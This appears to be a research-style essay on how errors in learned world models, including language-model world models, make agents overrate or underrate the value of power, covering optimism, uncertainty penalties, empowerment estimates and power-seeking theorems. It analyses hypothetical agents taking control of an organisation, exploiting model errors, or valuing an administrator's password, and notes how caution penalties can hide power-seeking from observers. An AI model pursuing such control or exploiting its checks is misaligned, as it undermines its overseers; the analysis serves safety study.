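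Imagining longer sequences reduces this dependence, because the weight on the final estimate falls to 0.53 after 64 steps and to 0.006 after 512. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained agents on imagined sequences that were often this long and found that versions with short sequences failed because of severe overestimation. They ended each sequence where several learned models disagreed too much, which limits the build-up of prediction errors. Designers therefore have to compromise between short sequences, which rely on unchecked values, and long ones, which rely on many uncertain predictions.

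An invented state can combine both problems, because the agent can never visit it to find out what it is worth. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani, 2020) argues that agents go wrong when they update the values of real states toward those of simulated ones. Its experiments with four ways of learning from a model supported this explanation and suggested that the one method that avoids such updates is more robust to model errors.

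### Optimism by design

Some agents are designed to overrate unfamiliar states so that they will explore. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gives the agent a starting model in which every action earns the highest possible reward and leads to a fictitious state that gives that same reward at every step. Once the agent has tried an action often enough, it replaces the assumed outcome with the results it observed. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that this agent either does nearly as well as possible or has a good chance of learning something new.

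R-max keeps states with many options overrated for longer. A state is worth as much as its best action, so the hall keeps the highest possible value until the agent knows all eight doors. If the agent needs 100 trials to know a door, the hall stays overrated for 800 visits and the corridor for only 100. The proof requires far more trials, about 110 billion per action for the building's 12 states, with rewards up to 1, a planning period of ten steps and a tolerance of 0.1. Practical versions therefore need a much lower threshold.

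However, this optimism comes from a lack of data, so the agent initially values an unexplored cupboard as highly as an unexplored hall. The overestimate also disappears with experience, if the agent can keep trying. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider their results most relevant to environments where the agent can reach any state from any other. If taking power is irreversible, an optimistic agent may get only one try.

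Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, use a milder form of optimism. They train the model to fit its data and, to a lesser extent, to predict high returns for the agent's current policy. In simplified form, training maximises

α × (predicted return) + (average log-probability of the recorded transitions)

Suppose opening a door earns a reward of 1, and the data contain one successful attempt and one failure. Without optimism, the model estimates a 50% chance of success. With α = 0.5, it chooses the probability p that maximises 0.5p + 0.5 log p + 0.5 log(1 − p), which is about 62%. With α = 0.05, the estimate is 51%. In the theory behind the method, α shrinks toward zero as data accumulate.

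This change raised the average score of DreamerV3, an agent that learns inside a world model, from 97% to 153% of human level on a set of Atari games. Overestimation can therefore be useful, because it stops an agent from settling too early for what it already knows. But the training favours transitions that lead to higher predicted reward, whether or not they lead to more options. The researchers did not measure options.

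### Real power and imaginary power

An agent that overrates power may gain real power that is worth less to it than predicted, or it may pursue power that does not exist. Suppose the corridor's room is worth 0.6, and the model predicts 0.8 for each of the hall's eight rooms, which are actually worth 0.5. The agent turns right and gives up 0.1 per step, but it reaches a hall with eight working doors, where it would probably be well placed to achieve a new goal if someone gave it one. If the model instead predicts a door to the hall where there is a solid wall, the agent gains no options and wastes its time.

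When a model overrates power that is real, the agent can actually obtain that power, so this error is a greater concern for predicting power-seeking than imagining power that doesn't exist. It may also be harder to correct. In the hall, all eight doors open as the model predicted, and only the rewards are lower than expected. An agent that keeps walking into a wall gets clear evidence that its model is wrong, although the evidence helps only if the agent is still learning.

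In the clearest examples of invented options, the Doom agent's vanishing fireballs and the robot arm's false grasps, the power exists only in the model. But edge-of-reach and unexplored states can be real, so an agent drawn to them may gain real options, only a few, or none.

*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that pursue unreachable targets. In its grid game, the player needs a sword and a shield to defeat a monster, and can't drop either item after picking it up. A learned model may generate targets that can't exist, such as a scene without the player. It may also generate real states that the player can no longer reach, such as one without the sword after the player has picked it up.

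In this game, the real but unreachable states lack an item that the player already holds, so an agent that pursues one is not trying to collect more equipment. In other environments, the unreachable state could be a position of power that was available earlier. The researchers added a component that learns to estimate whether the agent can reach a target and rejects targets that seem unreachable. With this component, the agents pursued far fewer impossible targets.

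An agent can also do harm while acting on a false prediction. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving. An agent that wrongly expects no resistance could similarly cause damage before its attempt to take control fails.

A model can also correctly predict what power would allow but overestimate the chance of getting it. In the organisation example, the planner predicts that all five people will give way. The attempt fails 31 times out of 32, but when it succeeds, the agent gets all the control that the model predicted.

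## When do model errors hide the value of power?

A planner can't use an option that its model leaves out. Missing options make a state look less valuable than it is, and the model can miss more of them in a state that has many. An agent may also underestimate its power because it can't confirm from the data how many options it has, or pass up power because its designers made it avoid anything its model is uncertain about. Some have argued that safety requires this deliberate caution.

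### Options missing from the model

Suppose whoever collected the data for the fork example used only two of the hall's eight doors, and the model includes only those two. The hall's computed POWER falls from 8/9 to 2/3, and its empowerment from 3 bits to 1. Over randomly drawn goals, the agent turns right two times in three instead of eight times in nine, and its average reward per step falls from 9/10 to 3/4. The corridor has only one door, so a single recorded visit can cover all its options.

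Missing options hide a larger share of the hall's POWER under the picky goals described earlier, where each room has only a 1% chance of giving a reward. Losing six doors then cuts POWER from 0.077 to 0.020, a drop of 74%, compared with 25% for uniform rewards.

A neural network predicts something for every action, so it rarely omits a door altogether. If training minimises squared error, its prediction for an untried door tends toward an average of the outcomes that seem possible. Suppose the model predicts an average room, worth 1/2, behind each of the six untried doors. The hall's estimated value is then the value of the best option among the two known rooms and this average room. Averaged over random goals, that is 17/24, or about 0.71, which is slightly higher than the 2/3 for the two known rooms alone but well below the 8/9 for all eight rooms.

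Blurring hides value because it removes the benefit of choosing. An agent that knew the six rooms could pick the best one, but the model gives the planner six copies of the average. The inequality behind maximization bias, E[max Xᵢ] ≥ max E[Xᵢ], also explains this error. When the Xᵢ are noisy estimates, taking the highest makes a state look too good, but here they are real outcomes that the model has averaged, so taking the highest average makes the state look too bad.

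A planner can also overlook options that its model predicts correctly. This can happen when its search follows a policy prior, as MuZero's does, because it then seldom simulates unusual actions.

Salge and colleagues point out that uncertainty about the effects of actions also lowers an agent's estimate of its empowerment. Suppose the model gives each door's true destination a probability of only 50% and spreads the rest evenly over the other seven rooms. The hall's computed empowerment is then 3 − 1 − 0.5 × log₂ 7, or about 0.6 bits, although each door reliably leads to a different room. The corridor's empowerment is already zero, so it can't fall. So even if the model is equally uncertain everywhere, the gap between option-rich and option-poor states shrinks.

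The estimate also falls if the agent confuses situations in which its actions have different effects. For example, suppose one building has a button that opens the left door and another that opens the right, and a second building has the wiring reversed. An agent that knows which building it is in has 1 bit of empowerment. If it can't tell the buildings apart and each is equally likely, each button seems to open each door half the time, and the computed empowerment is zero.

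Salge and colleagues leave open how an agent should distinguish truly random states from states it has not yet learned to predict. A teleporter with random destinations will still have no empowerment after a million trials, while the hall's estimated empowerment will rise toward 3 bits as the agent learns.

### Options that the data can't confirm

Very high empowerment is hard to measure even with a lot of data. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider methods that compute a lower bound on mutual information from N independent samples. They require the bound to be correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the true distribution. They prove that with 50 or more samples, such a method will report at most

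2 ln N + 5

at least 96% of the time, however large the true value is. The limit is in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

With a million samples, the limit is 32.6 nats, or about 47 bits. An agent that controls 100 independent on-off switches has 100 bits of empowerment, because it can produce 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. A method with this guarantee would need at least 92 trillion samples to confirm all 100 bits.

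The proof uses the same reasoning as the birthday paradox. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 trips to randomly chosen rooms and never sees the same room twice. The building could have infinitely many rooms, but if it had only 100 million, the agent would see no repeats 99.5% of the time. A method that must be right about both buildings can't reliably report more than the smaller one's 26.6 bits. The theorem's limit for 1,000 samples is close, at 27.1 bits.

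The theorem limits estimates of power, not predictions of the next state. A model can learn what each of the 100 switches does from a few trials and then predict the result of any combination. If the switches are independent, the agent can add up their contributions to get 100 bits. The theorem rules out only guarantees that hold without assumptions such as independence, and McAllester and Stratos propose a method that can measure large values but has no guarantee.

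The limit also doesn't matter in small cases like the hall, since even 50 samples allow a bound of 18.5 bits. It matters mainly for agents that pursue empowerment and for people who want a guaranteed measurement of an agent's power. Those people would understate the power of the most powerful agents by the largest amount.

Using a fixed set of skills caps measured empowerment at a much lower value. With the 50 skills Garg and colleagues used, the mutual information between skill and outcome can't exceed log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits.

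Some models lose information about the next state for a related reason. In *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) studied networks that learn to represent images by maximising an estimate of mutual information. One common method trains the network to pick the true next image from among random ones. Suppose there are 100 candidates, and each of ten objects in the scene can be in any of 100 places. The positions of two objects identify the right image 99% of the time, so the network gains almost nothing by learning about the other eight. Ozair and colleagues found that such networks often represent only some of what varies in a scene. A world model can't predict what the agent could do with a tool if the representation it relies on leaves that tool out.

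Cruder estimates can make empowerment look much too high. Salge and colleagues warn that this can happen with very few samples, because each action can seem to have its own outcome. Suppose a teleporter has eight buttons and eight destinations, and every button sends the agent to a random one. If the agent presses each button once and treats the results as fixed, it will find about five different destinations on average and estimate its empowerment at about 2.4 bits, although the true figure is zero. Scarce data therefore hide options only if the estimation method is cautious or spreads probability over many outcomes.

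### Planners that avoid uncertainty

Many agents that learn from fixed datasets avoid uncertain actions by design, so that they don't exploit errors in the model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, do this by subtracting a penalty from every reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error for action a in state s, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The agent plans as if r̃ were its real reward. Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, every policy's true return is at least as high as its penalised return in the model.

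This guarantee can require a very large penalty. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the general version of the proof uses a λ of 99, so an error of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99 at every step. In practice, Yu and colleagues estimate the error from the model's predicted variance, which gives no strict guarantee.

In the fork, suppose the model correctly values the corridor at 1/2 and the hall at 8/9, with uncertainties of 0.05 and 0.5. The planner compares 1/2 − 0.05λ with 8/9 − 0.5λ. It chooses the hall when λ is below (8/9 − 1/2)/(0.5 − 0.05), or about 0.86, and the corridor when λ is larger. The planner acts as if the hall were worth less than 8/9, even though the model predicts its value correctly.

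The penalty can put the hall at a disadvantage even if the data include as many visits to the hall as to the corridor. With equal visits, the square-root rule makes each hall door's uncertainty about 2.8 times the corridor's. If the corridor's uncertainty is 0.05, each hall door's is about 0.14, and the planner turns left once λ exceeds about 4.3.

Part of the penalty may only cancel maximization bias. With eight equally good rooms and independent normal errors, that bias is 1.42 standard deviations. If u equals one standard deviation, a λ of 1.42 offsets it, and only a larger λ makes the hall look worse than it is. If one room is clearly the best, there is almost no bias to offset, so even a small penalty makes the hall look worse than it is.

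*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a sharper cutoff. It labels each state-action pair as known or unknown. In the planner's model, every unknown action leads to a state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every step. If two of the hall's doors are known and the other six lead to HALT, the hall's POWER is 2/3, the same as if the six doors were missing from the model.

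An action counts as known only if the method can guarantee that the model predicts its outcome accurately. The planner may therefore avoid doors that the model predicts perfectly, so this kind of masking can happen without any model error. Yu and colleagues note that a softer penalty lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, while a hard cutoff ends the plan at the first unknown action.

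Kidambi and colleagues also calculate how much this caution can cost. With plenty of data from the same source and an ideal planner, the loss compared with the best policy is at most about

2R/(1 − γ) × E[γᵀ]

where R is the largest possible reward or cost per step and T is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown action. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 196 if the unknown action comes after two steps, out of a largest possible loss of 200. If it comes after 500 steps, the limit is 1.3. Pessimism can therefore be very costly if a valuable but unknown option is close by.

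*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a similar method, in which imagined plans stop in uncertain regions and receive zero reward from then on. This steers a planner away from those regions only if it predicts positive reward elsewhere. If every step gave a reward of −1, the planner would rate ending up in an unknown region as the best available outcome, unless the designer adjusted the rewards.

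The effect of an uncertainty penalty also depends on which kind of uncertainty it measures. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, penalties like MOPO's typically target uncertainty caused by a lack of data, which they estimate from the disagreement among several trained models. Models trained on many trips through a teleporter will all predict that its destination is random, so the penalty will be small. A penalty based on predicted variance, like the one Yu and colleagues used, can also discourage actions whose randomness the model predicts accurately.

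### A safety measure and its costs

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, argues that powerful agents need a discount like this to be safe. The paper is about agents that don't resist when authorised people change their goals or shut them down. Holtman writes that any powerful agent with an imperfect world model must estimate how uncertain its predictions are and place less value on very uncertain outcomes, or it will have an incentive to find and exploit random errors in the weakest parts of its model.

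If Holtman is right, protecting a planner against imaginary opportunities also masks some real ones. A predicted value of 8/9 for the hall could be correct or too high, and the prediction alone doesn't show which, so a penalty for uncertainty lowers the hall's score in both cases. Holtman makes this point without proof in a short note on extending his framework, but the experiments described earlier, in which planners exploited model errors, support his premise.

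However, a penalty for uncertainty favours familiar positions, which may be powerful ones. Suppose the corridor's room is worth 0.6 and the hall's best room is worth 0.5, but most of the data come from the hall, so the uncertainties are 0.5 for the corridor and 0.05 for the hall. The agent should turn left, but it turns right if λ exceeds about 0.22. Similarly, an agent trained on the records of managers with large budgets might avoid giving up control of a budget because it has little data on working without one.

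A penalty also stops the agent from finding real improvements. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in self-driving cars. A planner that considers only the actions in its training data can hardly drive better than the drivers who produced the data, but its model is unreliable for other actions. Records of competent driving contain few mistakes, so a model trained on them may not predict what happens after a mistake.

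Qu and colleagues therefore add the missing data instead of penalising uncertainty. In a simulator, they let partly trained agents and deliberately disturbed drivers make mistakes, while an expert system labels every state with the action it would have taken. The model then keeps learning from its own planner's driving. On simulated test routes, the system completed 95% of the route on average, more than any method they compared it with.

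How much pessimism hurts performance depends on the task. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares four policies trained on the same fixed data for a simulated control task. The most optimistic policy maximised the return that the model predicted, and the most pessimistic one minimised uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy did best when the agents continued learning on the original task, but the most optimistic one did best when the researchers changed the environment's dynamics and rewards. They found the same reversal in four other settings with different tasks and data.

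This suggests that designers will be most tempted to reduce the penalty when they want an agent to handle a new task, which is also when its model is most likely to have gaps. The researchers' method, HiP3, keeps several policies with different degrees of optimism and chooses among them at every step of the new task. With such a system, an agent that avoided the hall during its original training could head for it soon after deployment.

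### How long the masking lasts

More data can remove the effect of a penalty even if λ stays the same. Suppose the hall's uncertainty starts at 0.5 and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, while the corridor's stays at 0.05. With λ = 1, the planner starts to turn right once it has about 1.3 times its original data on the hall. It needs about 4.2 times the original data with λ = 2, and about 15 times with λ = 5. However large λ is, 100 times the original data is enough, because the hall is then no more uncertain than the corridor. With a perfect model, the penalty disappears, as it did in Sims and colleagues' experiment.

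If the agent collects its own data, though, masking can keep itself going. An agent that overrates the hall goes there and finds out that it was wrong. An agent that underrates the hall stays away, so it never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Masking may therefore last longer than amplification in an agent that learns only from its own choices. (R-max, which is optimistic about unknown states, avoids this by trying them.)

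The protection is much weaker if many agents share their data. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each have an independent 1% chance of trying a door the agent usually avoids. The chance that at least one does is 99.996%, and every copy can then learn from the result. New training data from people could fill the same gap without any agent exploring.

An agent may not need retraining to find a better option that its training data don't cover. Ni and colleagues show this with two slot machines. The training data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. An ensemble of models is about ten times as uncertain about the second, so an agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always plays the first, whatever the second pays. Ni and colleagues also trained an agent without this penalty to do well on average across the models in the ensemble. This agent remembers its results, so it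 can try the second machine after deployment and then stay with the better one.

For example, suppose such an agent has 100 plays, tries the second machine ten times and then always chooses correctly. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, the agent wins 90 times on average, compared with 50 for an agent that sticks to the first. If it pays out only 10% of the time, the agent wins 46 times on average. By keeping the agent on the first machine, the penalty would save four wins in the bad case but lose 40 in the good one. The comparison would be very different if a single bad try could cause a disaster.

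Ni and colleagues applied the same approach to simulated control tasks. Across 33 datasets, it performed about as well as leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven. It did best on poor-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage. The method doesn't lower the value of uncertain actions, so pessimism is not essential for good performance with fixed data.

One possible reply is that designers can keep pessimism even if it isn't essential. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a penalty like MOPO's to train real robots from recorded data. Designers have a good reason to accept somewhat lower performance where mistakes have serious consequences.

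But keeping λ fixed only keeps the agent cautious about unfamiliar things. It doesn't keep the agent uninterested in power, because the penalty no longer counts against the hall once the hall is familiar. To make masking last, the designers would also have to control which data the model receives, including data from other agents. That may be feasible for a robot with one fixed job, but would be difficult for an agent that people regularly update and give new tasks.

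A penalty on a specific outcome is more durable. Qu and colleagues' planner subtracts a penalty for the predicted risk of a collision, and better data make that prediction more accurate without removing the penalty. A penalty on gaining control over people or resources could work the same way if designers could define and measure that control well enough.

Masking also makes it hard to predict an agent's later behaviour from its present behaviour. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that an agent's goal favours the hall, and we watch it turn left. If its model is accurate and it has no penalty, we can conclude that its goal favours the corridor. If the penalty is so large that the agent would turn left with either goal, the probability is still 50%.

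Researchers could get better evidence by running the same agent in a simulator with the correct transition function, with and without the penalty. If the agent turns left with its learned model but right with the correct one, gaps in the learned model were hiding the value of the hall.

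## Is the answer different when the world model is a language model?

A language model can learn about positions of power from text, even if no agent in its training data has held one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the interaction history and the agent's latest action. For example, when an agent runs a Python script, the model might predict an out-of-memory error. WebDreamer, a web-browsing agent described in the 2026 survey *World Models*, plans by predicting the results of several actions this way before it clicks on anything.

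Language models learn by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Zhu points out that this can also teach a model how the world responds to actions. If a text alternates between observations and actions, its probability is a product of terms of the form

P(action | history) × P(next observation | history, action)

and the factor on the right is a world model. Most text doesn't have this form, so further training on records of interaction usually improves the predictions.

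### What people write about power

News, history and biography focus on presidents, generals and company founders, so positions of power are probably much more common in text than in life. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web text as following a steep power law, in which most knowledge appears infrequently. Powerful people are likely to be among the few subjects that appear often. In the fork example, the text may cover the hall extensively and leave out the corridor.

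But those books may all describe the same option, because writers usually report what a leader did and less often what else the leader could have done. Manuals, laws and game guides partly make up for this, because they describe actions whether or not anyone has taken them. For example, a server's manual may list commands that no administrator in the training data ever used.

Writers also choose dramatic cases. Suppose 1,000 people try to take control of an organisation and 100 succeed. If writers cover half of the successes and 5% of the failures, the text contains 50 successes and 45 failures. A model that learned the odds from this text would put the chance of success at 53%, when the true rate is 10%. The bias could also go the other way, since a failed coup may attract more attention than a quiet promotion.

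There are few written records of AI systems holding power, and many of the stories about it are fiction, so a language model has to generalise from human leaders and fictional machines. People may resist an AI system that controls a budget more than they would resist a human manager, or they may not notice it. An AI system could also have options that no human leader has had, such as running many copies of itself, and there is little historical evidence about where those lead.

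### Frequent subjects and forgotten alternatives

Language models are generally more accurate about subjects that appear often in text. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, write short biographies. A much smaller share of its claims were correct for people who rarely appear in text than for people who appear often.

More recent models seem to store rare facts but have trouble recalling them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts from the least-viewed 20% of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed 20%. Frontier models had stored almost as many of the rare facts as the popular ones, but without reasoning first, they recalled a much smaller share of the rare facts they had stored. So a language model that overlooks an option might be able to find it with a better question or more time to reason, without new data. Masking would then be less durable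 than in a model that never had the data.

A model can also remember a subject without remembering the alternatives. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions for which reliable sources give different answers. For instance, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both answers to 52% of the questions, only one to 45%, and neither to 2%.

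The researchers also counted how many documents in a public collection of web text supported each answer. An increase of one standard deviation in support for the less common answer was associated with a 15-percentage-point rise in the share of complete answers. The same increase for the more common answer was associated with a 10-point drop in the share of complete failures, but a 14-point rise in the share of replies that gave only one of the two answers. These are correlations, and the models' training data may differ from the public collection. If options work the same way, more text about a famous decision would improve a model's recall of the decision but not of the alternatives.

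The share of complete answers also varied by subject. Averaged over the models, it was 39% for people, organisations and events, but only 12% for government and civic affairs. Pan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia, which developers often repeat in training data, exposes models more to prominent people than to details such as vote counts. A model might therefore contain a lot of information about a prime minister but much less about the procedures through which a prime minister acts.

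For 206 of the questions, none of the 32 models gave both answers. This is a problem for planners that estimate uncertainty from disagreement between models, since the models won't disagree about an alternative they all leave out.

All this evidence is indirect. Recalling a birth date is different from knowing which options a state offers, and a model that recalls two conflicting dates may still predict the effects of actions poorly.

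### Text-based world models in unfamiliar worlds

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested those predictions directly in five text environments. They gave existing language models three examples of how an environment responds to actions, and also trained two small models on tens of thousands of recorded episodes. They counted a prediction as correct only if it exactly matched the environment's real response.

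The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples and for Qwen2.5-7B after training. The last column shows how well plans made inside the trained model worked in the real environment. Seven agents acted inside the trained model, and the researchers replayed their actions in the real environment. The column gives the success rate of these replays divided by the agents' success rate when they acted in the real environment from the start.

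| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trained Qwen2.5-7B | Replay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld (school science) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0.0% | 48.9% | not tested |

Exact matching understates the untrained model's accuracy, because a correct prediction in different words scores zero. Still, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes the large advantage of trained models as one of the field's most consistent findings.

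In ALFWorld, agents succeeded about as often in the trained models' simulations as in the real environment, even with new layouts and room types. WebShop was harder to simulate because a search can return a huge variety of products. Supplying real search results at the start raised the replay ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, from 0.56 to nearly 1.

World models were less reliable for unfamiliar behaviour. In ScienceWorld, a world model trained only on GPT-4o's episodes had a replay ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Training on the same number of episodes from four different agents raised this to 0.81. But both figures are based on low success rates, since GPT-4o-mini completed only 13% of tasks in the real environment. The average ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91 for four agents that contributed no training data, and fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.79, for the four that did. In MuZero, He and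 colleagues had also found larger errors for behaviour that an agent seldom shows. In ScienceWorld, however, the unfamiliar behaviour came from a weaker agent, so a world model trained on expert data may be least reliable for weaker agents.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperWorld*, came closer to varying the number of options. They trained small language models on text adventures with four rooms and eight objects, then tested them on new games of the same size and on games with eight rooms and sixteen objects. In the larger games, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that received the game's ordinary text was worse at predicting what an action would do, but almost as good at telling whether the action was possible. The share of cases in which it predicted an action's effects exactly fell from 71.5% to 60.3%, while its accuracy at telling whether an action was possible fell only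 from 96.5% to 94.4%.

The format of the game description made a big difference. The researchers also trained a model on a list of facts grouped by object, where one line might give a chest's location, contents, lock and matching key. Its accuracy fell only from 93.6% to 91.4%. Part of this advantage probably comes from extra information, since the ordinary text describes only the current room and what the player carries. The larger games also required longer quests, so the number of options may not be the only reason for the drop.

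The model that received ordinary text sometimes predicted options that the player didn't have. It often predicted that the player could open a locked chest, because the text mentioned the chest. The grouped facts helped a model predict that the player had to use the key first.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a planner that gave extra weight to the model's high-confidence predictions. Given the grouped facts, the planner won 23 of 30 games with this preference and 28 without it. The test was small and used games of the original size, but it is another case where caution about uncertain predictions made a planner miss good actions.

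Longer plans are harder in some settings. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* cites experiments with computer-using agents, in which models identified the next state fairly reliably but were much worse at planning whole procedures. The high replay ratios in the first three environments show that longer plans don't have to be harder when the rules are simple and the training data are plentiful.

### Asking a language model to measure empowerment

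*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) compares two ways of measuring how much control an agent has. The paper's own method, EELMA, learns from recorded episodes. It trains one network to tell the true future from random ones given the current state, and another to do the same given both the state and the agent's action. The more knowing the action helps, the higher the estimated empowerment.

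They also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score the empowerment of states. The prompt included the mathematical definition of empowerment and statistics on each state, such as the number of different actions taken there and the number of different states that followed. The tests used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods, and a small grid with boxes. In both, they could calculate empowerment directly by counting outcomes. EELMA's estimates differed from the direct ones by 0.7% to 28%, while the language model's scores were 10 to 25 times too high.

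Song and colleagues conclude that the language model mistook a variety of outcomes for control over them. This would be a form of amplification, but mainly of power that doesn't exist. It would be like assuming that a teleporter with random destinations gives as much control as the hall.

We can learn little from the size of the error, because the prompt set a scale of 0 to 10, while the direct estimates were in bits, and the paper describes no conversion. In another comparison on the same kinds of task, the direct estimates averaged 0.134 bits for the grid and 0.295 bits for the puzzle. The prompt's example of a good score was 3.25, about 24 times the grid average and 11 times the puzzle average. The difference in units could therefore produce the whole reported error.

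The prompt also defined empowerment using the best possible choice of actions, while the direct estimate used the actions the agent took, which usually gives a lower figure. The paper's example of the statistics lists actions and later states separately, without showing which action led to which state. The language model would need that information to distinguish control from chance, unless it worked out the answer from the rules of the game. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of amplification. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also well behind current models.

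EELMA can give high scores for useless variety. In a customer-service test where agents completed only 3–7% of tasks, it scored smaller models higher than larger ones because they invented many invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message. The agents controlled which error message appeared, but this didn't help them do anything else.

A more realistic example of gaining options is logging in to a website. Song and colleagues modified a shop's administration site so that agents had to find a username and password before they could use it. With a memory of one previous step, GPT-4o logged in during 137 of 182 attempts, while GPT-4o-mini never did. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when GPT-4o typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure partly reflects estimation error.)

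A world model trained only on GPT-4o-mini's attempts would have no data from behind the login page. This gap is like the missing iron pickaxes in Crafter, except that a language model may have learned about similar administration pages from other text.

One wrong prediction about the login could also hide everything the login gives access to. In *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as world models in 31 text environments. They found that success depended mainly on a few key steps, and that the total number of steps was a weaker guide to a task's difficulty.

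### Choices that close off success

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a language world model can be most useful at the choices that matter most. They trained three versions of one small language model: one to choose actions, one to predict the next observation, and a critic to estimate the chance of completing the task from there. They tested the system in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

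The researchers checked the system's judgments by returning to a random step of an episode, trying a different action and playing on to the end. They then looked at pairs of actions where one attempt succeeded and the other failed. Late in training on ScienceWorld, the system had preferred the successful action in 84% of these pairs when the gap between its two estimates was in roughly the top fifth. When the gap was smaller, it did little better than chance.

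Many of the large gaps came from choices that made success impossible. In one task, the agent has to select a non-living thing and move it into a box. It can select the air, but it can't then put the air in the box. The critic's estimated chance of success was 0.03 to 0.34 after selecting the air, depending on the training run, and 0.54 to 0.80 after going to the hallway. In 24 continuations from each choice, the agent never succeeded after selecting the air and succeeded 19 times after going to the hallway.

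Li and colleagues found a similar benefit in WebShop, where buying a product ends the episode. Agents did better in every case when they simulated the purchase first and bought only if the model predicted success. With up to ten such checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 35%.

These results count against the idea that models generally fail when options are at stake, but they don't show that predictions are more accurate in those cases. Suppose the error in the estimated difference between two actions has a standard deviation of 0.1 everywhere. The system will almost always rank the actions correctly if the true difference is 0.5, but only 58% of the time if it is 0.02.

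The 84% figure also doesn't rule out masking. If the model fails to predict that one of two actions leads to something valuable, its estimates for the two will probably be close. The pair then counts as a small-gap pair, and the system performed near chance on those.

An experiment in ALFWorld shows how hard it is to predict new options. The world model predicted the next observation exactly 99.7% of the time when that observation followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of the time when it revealed new objects. Even a perfect model can't predict with certainty what is inside a closed cabinet. The predictions still helped the agent choose among four proposed actions. Its success rate was 56.9% when it chose by majority vote, 66.4% when it used the predicted results, and 70.4% when it used the true results. When the researchers removed newly revealed objects from the true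 results, the rate fell to 59.1%, so much of the benefit of looking ahead came from discovering new objects.

The findings of Gao and colleagues are compatible with those of Song and colleagues because the two groups asked different questions. Gemini estimated how much control a state gives, whatever the goal, without training on real outcomes in these environments. Gao and colleagues' system judged which action was better for one particular task, after learning from thousands of real successes and failures. A model could be good at recognizing that an action ruins its task but bad at counting its options.

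An ordinary planner only needs to judge how useful a state is for its current task. But an agent that reasons in words may also estimate how useful an administrator's password would be for later tasks. If it mistakes a variety of possible outcomes for control over them, it could overrate the password, even if it correctly predicts what the password does for its current task.

Gao and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that a language world model gets worse when an agent moves beyond the model's training data. They trained one world model on the agent's early experience, then stopped updating it while the agent kept improving. Late in training on ScienceWorld, the system with this frozen model preferred the successful action in only 53–64% of the pairs with large gaps, compared with 88–93% for a system that kept updating its model. This comparison used only one training run for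 each system, and the frozen model had trained only on experience from a much weaker agent. An agent that quickly gains new abilities could have the same problem if its world model isn't updated quickly enough.

The system can also miss an option because the agent never queries the world model about it. The agent compares only the actions it proposes, and these often vary little. The researchers gave the agent up to eight tries to propose a different action at a random step, but it repeated its original action every time in about a third of cases in ScienceWorld and 39–60% of cases in ALFWorld.

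## What do model errors do to the theorems that predict power-seeking?

The best-known mathematical case for power-seeking is a counting argument. In the fork example, nine different rewards can be arranged among the nine rooms in 9! = 362,880 ways. The corridor's room has the highest reward in 40,320 arrangements and one of the hall's rooms has it in the other 322,560, so eight times as many arrangements favour turning right. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result for agents that act optimally in a known environment. A planner with a learned model can use only the model's predictions, so model errors can change the count.

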